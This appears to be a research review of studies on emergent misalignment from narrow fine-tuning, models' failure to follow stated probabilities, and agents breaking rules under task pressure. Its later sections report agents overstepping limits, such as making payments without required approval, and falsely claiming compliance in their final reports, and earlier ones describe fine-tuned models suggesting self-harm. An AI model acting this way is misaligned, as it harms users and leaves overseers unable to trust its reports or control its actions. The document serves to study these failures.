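Emergent misalignment is an example of behaviour spreading to prompts a model was not trained on. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write code with hidden vulnerabilities also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm when asked an everyday question. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may cover only one narrow subject.

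Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways of preventing this spread. They fine-tuned models on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked general questions. They also checked whether each defence still let the model learn harmless tasks and the narrow behaviour in the data, since a defence that blocks all learning would be useless to customers. Their overall ratings include these:

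| Defence | Prevents the spread | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the fine-tuning data | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Adding random general examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding selected general examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Judging by the third rating, the penalty on the fine-tuning prompts reduced harm on other prompts because it stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so there was less of it to carry over to them. For the same reason, the penalty did poorly on a made-up arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's.

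A divergence penalty on the training prompts opposes new behaviour most strongly where the task requires the largest change. For example, suppose the training data always give answer A to a prompt, and the loss for that prompt is −ln π(A) + D(π‖Q), where π is the trained policy and Q is the original model. The policy that minimises this loss gives A 78% of the time if the original model gives it half the time, but only 28% of the time if the original model gives it 1% of the time.

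The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to broad misalignment being easier to learn than narrow misalignment, because it needs smaller parameter changes and is more stable.

Penalising divergence on unrelated prompts would avoid the direct conflict, since developers want to keep the reference's answers to those prompts. Kaczér and colleagues' comparison has no explicit penalty of this kind, but one variant comes close by adding general prompts to the training data, with answers written by the original model Q. The average of −ln π over Q's answers equals D(Q‖π) plus a constant, so training on enough of these answers has the same effect as a KL penalty on the added prompts. The ratings in the table are instead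 for ready-made answers from an existing dataset, which pull the model towards good general behaviour but not specifically towards its own earlier answers. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that these ready-made answers tended to make the model less coherent.

The developers' choice of prompts to add matters a great deal. The successful version picks examples whose answers have much lower probability under several deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model. Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals, and training on them made answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. The added data can be 1% to 50% as large as the fine-tuning set, and the extra computation grows with the amount added.

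This defence was rated best in the comparison, and it reduces learning less than the KL penalty does. It requires the provider to train misaligned models beforehand and to have some idea of what the misalignment will look like. The researchers used misaligned models trained on subjects other than the one under test, which reasonably imitates an unforeseen dataset. But all of these models came from the same few kinds of bad advice and bad code, so a customer's data could still push the model in a direction that the selected examples don't oppose.

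## Whether models follow probabilities and rules stated in the prompt

Developers of a language-model agent can write a constraint in the prompt, such as "defer to a person in half of cases" or "never approve a claim without a receipt", instead of training the model to satisfy it. This takes almost no effort, and they can change the wording at any time. But compliance then depends on how earlier training taught the model to treat instructions, because a prompt has no multiplier that rises until the policy complies.

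### Asking for a 70/30 split

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a set of options with stated probabilities and asked it to pick one. They repeated each request in 200 separate calls, so the model never saw its earlier picks. Many deployed agents also handle each case without a record of the others.

| Stated probabilities | Picks in 200 calls |
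|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| A 30%, B 70% | B every time |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | First option 98% of the time |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | First option every time |
| 50%, 0, 0, 0, 50% | First option every time |
| Always the fifth option | Fifth option every time |

The second row is a response test. Swapping the numbers made GPT-4o switch from always picking A to always picking B, so the instruction had an effect, but the share of A should have fallen by only 40 percentage points. The first row also fails the binding test, because GPT-4o picked A every time even when the prompt stated no probabilities.

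The fifth row combines two constraints, a ban on the three middle options and an even split between the other two. GPT-4o followed the ban in every answer but ignored the split. The ban applies to each answer separately, while the split can only be met or missed across many answers.

The failure comes from the probabilities the model assigns, not from a lack of randomness. A language model gives each possible token a probability, and a separate program then draws one at random. To produce a 70/30 split, the model only has to give A a probability of 0.7. Instead, GPT-4o's log-probabilities for A and B differed by 14.75 nats, so B would come up about once in 2.5 million draws. The gap was 6.5 nats with no probabilities in the prompt, so asking for a 70/30 split increased the probability of A.

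Developers can flatten a model's probabilities by raising the sampling temperature, which divides all gaps between log-probabilities by the same number. Turning a gap of 14.75 nats into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but GPT-4o's interface allows at most 2.

### Newer models and an agent on patrol

The main experiments used GPT-4o and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which were small or old by 2026. In an appendix, Jang and colleagues repeated some of the tests on five other models. The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer:

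| Model | 70/30 split | 50/50 split between two of five options | Random whole number from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampling | 70% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 78% (42) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 65% | 11% (73) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 95% | 100% (47) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 94.5% | 89% (53) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 77.5% | 91% (42) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 79.2% | 33% (1) |

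GPT-5.4 came much closer than the others, so total collapse onto one answer isn't inevitable. But GPT-5.4 would still be a poor choice for a task that needs a fair coin. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran the broadest test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, covering 11 models and 15 distributions. When each sample was requested separately, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution.

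Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, show how an attacker could exploit this in an agent. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker who watched the agent and then hit the server it inspected least would succeed 75% of the time if the sampling were perfect. Over 1,024 separate calls, the choices of Gemini 3 Flash would have let this attacker succeed 96.6% of the time, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash 99.9%. The models could identify uniform choice as the best strategy, but each had a server that it almost never inspected. A refund agent told to send a random tenth of claims to an auditor could fail in the same way, and a dishonest customer might learn which claims are never audited.

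None of these studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026. GPT-5.4's results suggest that newer models could do better, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on patrol than the earlier Gemini 3 Flash. Developers who rely on a stated probability should therefore measure how often the exact model they deploy makes each choice over many separate calls.

### Base and tuned models

Before developers tune a language model to follow instructions, it is a base model, trained only to predict text. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five stated distributions. They measured the total variation distance between the picks and the stated probabilities:

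| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also sampled poorly. Contrary to the average result, tuned Llama matched a 70/30 split to within 0.02, while its base version missed by 0.15. Differences in the prompts also weaken the comparison. Because base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples and gave the tuned models none.

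A second experiment removes this difference. Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the change that tuning had made to Qwen2.5's parameters to the base model. The average distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is strong evidence that the tuning itself causes much of the error.

OLMo-2 has a public version from each stage of tuning, so we can see where the error builds up. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after it learned to imitate example answers, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning added the least, but it also came last, when the model had less accuracy left to lose. The stages always ran in this order, so we can't tell from these figures what each would do alone. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions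 of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining, mostly on code, sampled slightly better than the original, so the error doesn't grow simply because a model is trained more.

Exact calculations support the same conclusion. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and calculated the probability each model gives every number, which avoids sampling noise. Tuning made the distribution less uniform in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models. For numbers from 1 to 30, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a distance from uniform of 0.135 before tuning and 0.966 after, with practically all of its probability on 17. Discarding unlikely tokens before drawing one, as many systems do, typically added only about 0.035 to the distance.

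Predictable models also do worse in games that reward randomness. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had Llama models hide in one of several places from an opponent that could see their probabilities. An ideal player escapes about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, while Meta's tuned version escaped 31.0% of the time.

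Jang and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training rewards answers. Training usually scores one answer at a time, so if one answer scores best, always giving that answer is optimal. But rewards alone can't explain the effect, because the tuned Mistral model's error more than doubled even though it learned only from examples, with no reinforcement learning.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it elsewhere

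GPT-4o can describe distributions it fails to sample. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one pick per call. Some included a description of the model's bias, 20 correct examples or a request to reason step by step. The average distance from the stated probabilities stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. It fell to 0.03 with each of two other prompts, one asking for a list of 20 picks and the other for the probabilities themselves.

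However, GPT-4o wrote its 20 picks in almost the same order in every call, so they weren't random draws, and anyone who had seen one list could predict the next. When the researchers asked for a list of one, the original failure returned in full. Zhao and colleagues also tested lists, and the median model passed on only 7% of their distributions.

Asking a model for the probabilities is more useful than asking it to make the draw, because an ordinary program can then draw from them. This also helps when the prompt doesn't state the distribution. Researchers sometimes simulate an opinion survey by asking a model to answer in the role of many different people. In such a test on 100 survey questions, the pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking GPT-4o directly for the distribution of answers reduced this to 0.22. A developer who needs accurate proportions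 would still have to check them against real data.

One of the eight failed prompts told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then pick A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but all of its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always picked A.

Gu and colleagues found that models do much better when they are given a random number than when they have to generate one themselves. In one case, they gave a Qwen3 model the number 0.639 and asked for one of seven colours. The model multiplied the number by 7, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, took the fifth colour. Over many such requests, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for uniform digits. Those with at least 8 billion also passed a test for a bell curve.

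Running code was a less reliable way for agents to get random numbers than one would expect. The Gemini models wrote code that called a standard random-number function. Each call ran in a fresh environment, which apparently started the generator from the same point, so the results repeated. Gu and colleagues then told the models to start the generator from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and sampled correctly, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line. Even with the correct code, requests made at nearly the same moment could produce some numbers more often than others.

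Showing a model all its earlier picks brought the overall proportions close to uniform for simple choices, but the model then tended to avoid whatever it had just picked, which makes the next choice easier to guess.

Gu and colleagues suggest a tool that generates random numbers and keeps its state between calls. A developer who wants half of all refund claims to go to a person could go further and have a program select that half before the claims reach the model. The program would guarantee the rate, as a check outside the network can guarantee a prohibition.

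### Training a model to follow any stated distribution

Khalifa and colleagues trained a separate policy for each required proportion. A model that followed proportions stated in the prompt would not need retraining when the proportion changed. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tried to train this skill with GRPO, the group-based algorithm used for reasoning models.

Scoring a group of answers by how closely it matches the stated probability doesn't work with GRPO if every answer gets the group's score. Suppose the prompt asks for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a group of 11 answers contains nine heads and two tails. The group is 82% heads, a distance of 0.118 from the target, so each answer might get a score of −0.118. GRPO subtracts the group's average, also −0.118, from each score. This leaves zero for every answer, so the model learns nothing from the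 group.

Arabi and colleagues give each answer its own score instead, which they call the witness advantage:

A = 2(q − p),

where q is the stated probability of that answer's outcome, and p is how often the *other* answers in the group have the same outcome. In the example:

| Answer | Stated probability q | Share of the other ten answers p | Score A | After subtracting the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
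| Heads (nine answers) | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.11 |
| Tails (two answers) | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.49 |

Training now makes heads less likely and tails more likely. If the model's true probability of heads is h, a heads answer scores 2(0.7 − h) on average and a tails answer scores the negative of that, so training stops shifting h, on average, when it reaches 0.7. More generally, Arabi and colleagues prove that the average update reduces the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the stated ones. Subtracting the group's average score adds a slight bias towards fewer outcomes. With the groups of 64 used in their experiments, this bias moves the best policy by at most 0.016 in total variation distance, if the model can represent any distribution.

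The size of the score matters as well as its sign. With the sign alone, an outcome that should occur once in 1,000 draws rarely appears among the other 63 answers, so it looks too rare and keeps gaining probability until it reaches about 1.1%. On distributions with many such outcomes, the median distance ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full score.

The formula also gives zero when all the answers in a group are the same, because each score then equals the average subtracted from it. With the 14.75-nat gap measured in GPT-4o, only about one in 40,000 groups of 64 answers would contain a B. The method therefore needs a model whose answers still vary a little, or some way to make them vary at the start.

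Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose answers did vary, on 80 distributions from five families, such as coins and counts of successes. They then tested it on 100 distributions from five families that training hadn't included. Even perfect sampling gives some distance when the number of draws is finite, so they subtracted that amount to get the excess distance. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions:

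| Method | Median excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best sampling temperature for each distribution | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

This tests transfer, and the result is mixed. The witness advantage cut the excess distance by 36%, to 0.376, without harming the model's other abilities. But that leaves more than a third of the probability on the wrong outcomes, which is too much for a constraint that matters. For familiar families with new parameters, the excess distance fell from 0.483 to 0.161. Supervised training reduced it further, to 0.094, but damaged the model's general abilities.

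Models can still have trouble matching the probability of a rare event when their total error is small. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. That is much closer to the target, but heads is still about eight times as likely as it should be. With the same error, an agent told to take a risky action once in 200 cases would take it about eight times.

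Results were much better on tasks with at most six possible answers. Arabi and colleagues trained the model to draw balls from urns and answer opinion questions according to stated proportions. This removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts, and 61% to 72% on a separate book-preference task that the model hadn't trained on. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points. The approach is promising for agents because an agent's choice between approving, rejecting and deferring looks more like these tasks than like the harder distributions. It still needs testing on larger models and on decisions that have their own reward.

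### Prohibitions with nothing pulling against them

Models follow stated prohibitions far better than stated proportions, at least in simple cases. Jang and colleagues tested a prohibition against a proper control. When they asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100 with no other rule, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they added that it must not pick 42, it never did so in 200 calls. The prohibition clearly binds, with a violation rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence. The remaining answers were no more random than before, as 37 made up 52% of them.

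Nothing in this test rewarded the model for picking 42. In actual work, though, an agent often has a task that it can't finish without breaking a rule. When a prompt states both a goal and a rule, the model decides how much weight to give each.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) measured how 12 models handle this conflict in 40 workplace scenarios. Some versions demand a particular result, while others only pressure the agent to meet a performance target. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most of the models broke constraints in at least 25% of cases.

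These rates show that many models don't satisfy the constraints, but a violation rate alone can't show whether a constraint binds.

### The same rule in two places

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the statement. It has 97 scenarios set in seven simulated organisations, with staff directories, internal documents and work tools. In each scenario, the agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment without a required approval. The person who assigned the task is away and has no authority to lift the rule. The agent can comply only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back.

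The same rule appeared either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the agent was told to consult. Each version was tested with and without pressure to finish, which consisted of instructions to keep working until the task was complete and up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped early. Software later checked the records for violations of the rule.

| Violation rate | Rule from user, no pressure | Rule from user, pressure | Rule in document, no pressure | Rule in document, pressure |
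|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 open models | 4.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 15.5% | 64.9% | 89.7% |

The models differed widely in how often they broke the rule. When the rule was in a document and there was no pressure, six models broke it in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Gemma 4 31B broke it in 66.0% of runs when it was in a document but only 1.5% when the user stated it, although pressure raised the rate for the user-stated rule to 12.4%. When the rule was in a document, pressure raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate from 5.7% to 14.4%, while GLM 5.3 had the lowest rate under pressure, at 1.0%.

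Moving the rule into the user's instruction therefore changed behaviour a great deal, which is good evidence that a rule stated there constrains the agent. However, some of the difference could arise because the user's version also names the items the rule covers, while in the other version the agent has to combine the document with what the work tools show.

Failure to read the rule explains very few of the violations. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model reviewed a sample of cases in which the agent followed the rule without pressure but broke it under pressure. In 87 of the 98 violations of document rules in this sample, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

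The controls for pressure are convincing. When the automatic message contained only a label, with no request to continue, violations didn't differ significantly from the runs without pressure in 23 of 24 comparisons. Half of the added violations occurred before any reminder, so the opening instructions to finish the task were enough to cause them. Developers commonly put such instructions in agents' prompts, often without thinking of them as weakening a safety rule.

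Lee and colleagues also ran the scenarios with no rule, but they changed the circumstances so that the action was permitted. These runs show whether an agent avoids violations only by doing very little. The smallest gpt-oss model acted least often in them, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the job. A stricter test of whether the rule binds the agent would remove the rule and leave everything else the same.

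These percentages apply to tasks designed so that the goal and the rule conflict. If such a conflict comes up in one task in 100, a violation rate of 43.6% means about four violations per 1,000 tasks. The experiments used only one system for running the agents and no proprietary models, so the rates for closed models from the largest developers could be quite different.

Developers can't rely on an agent's own account to count its violations. In the reviewed sample, the final report falsely claimed compliance after 60 of 178 violations. Gemma 4 26B did this in 12 of 20 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. Lee and colleagues could count the violations accurately only because the work tools kept their own records.
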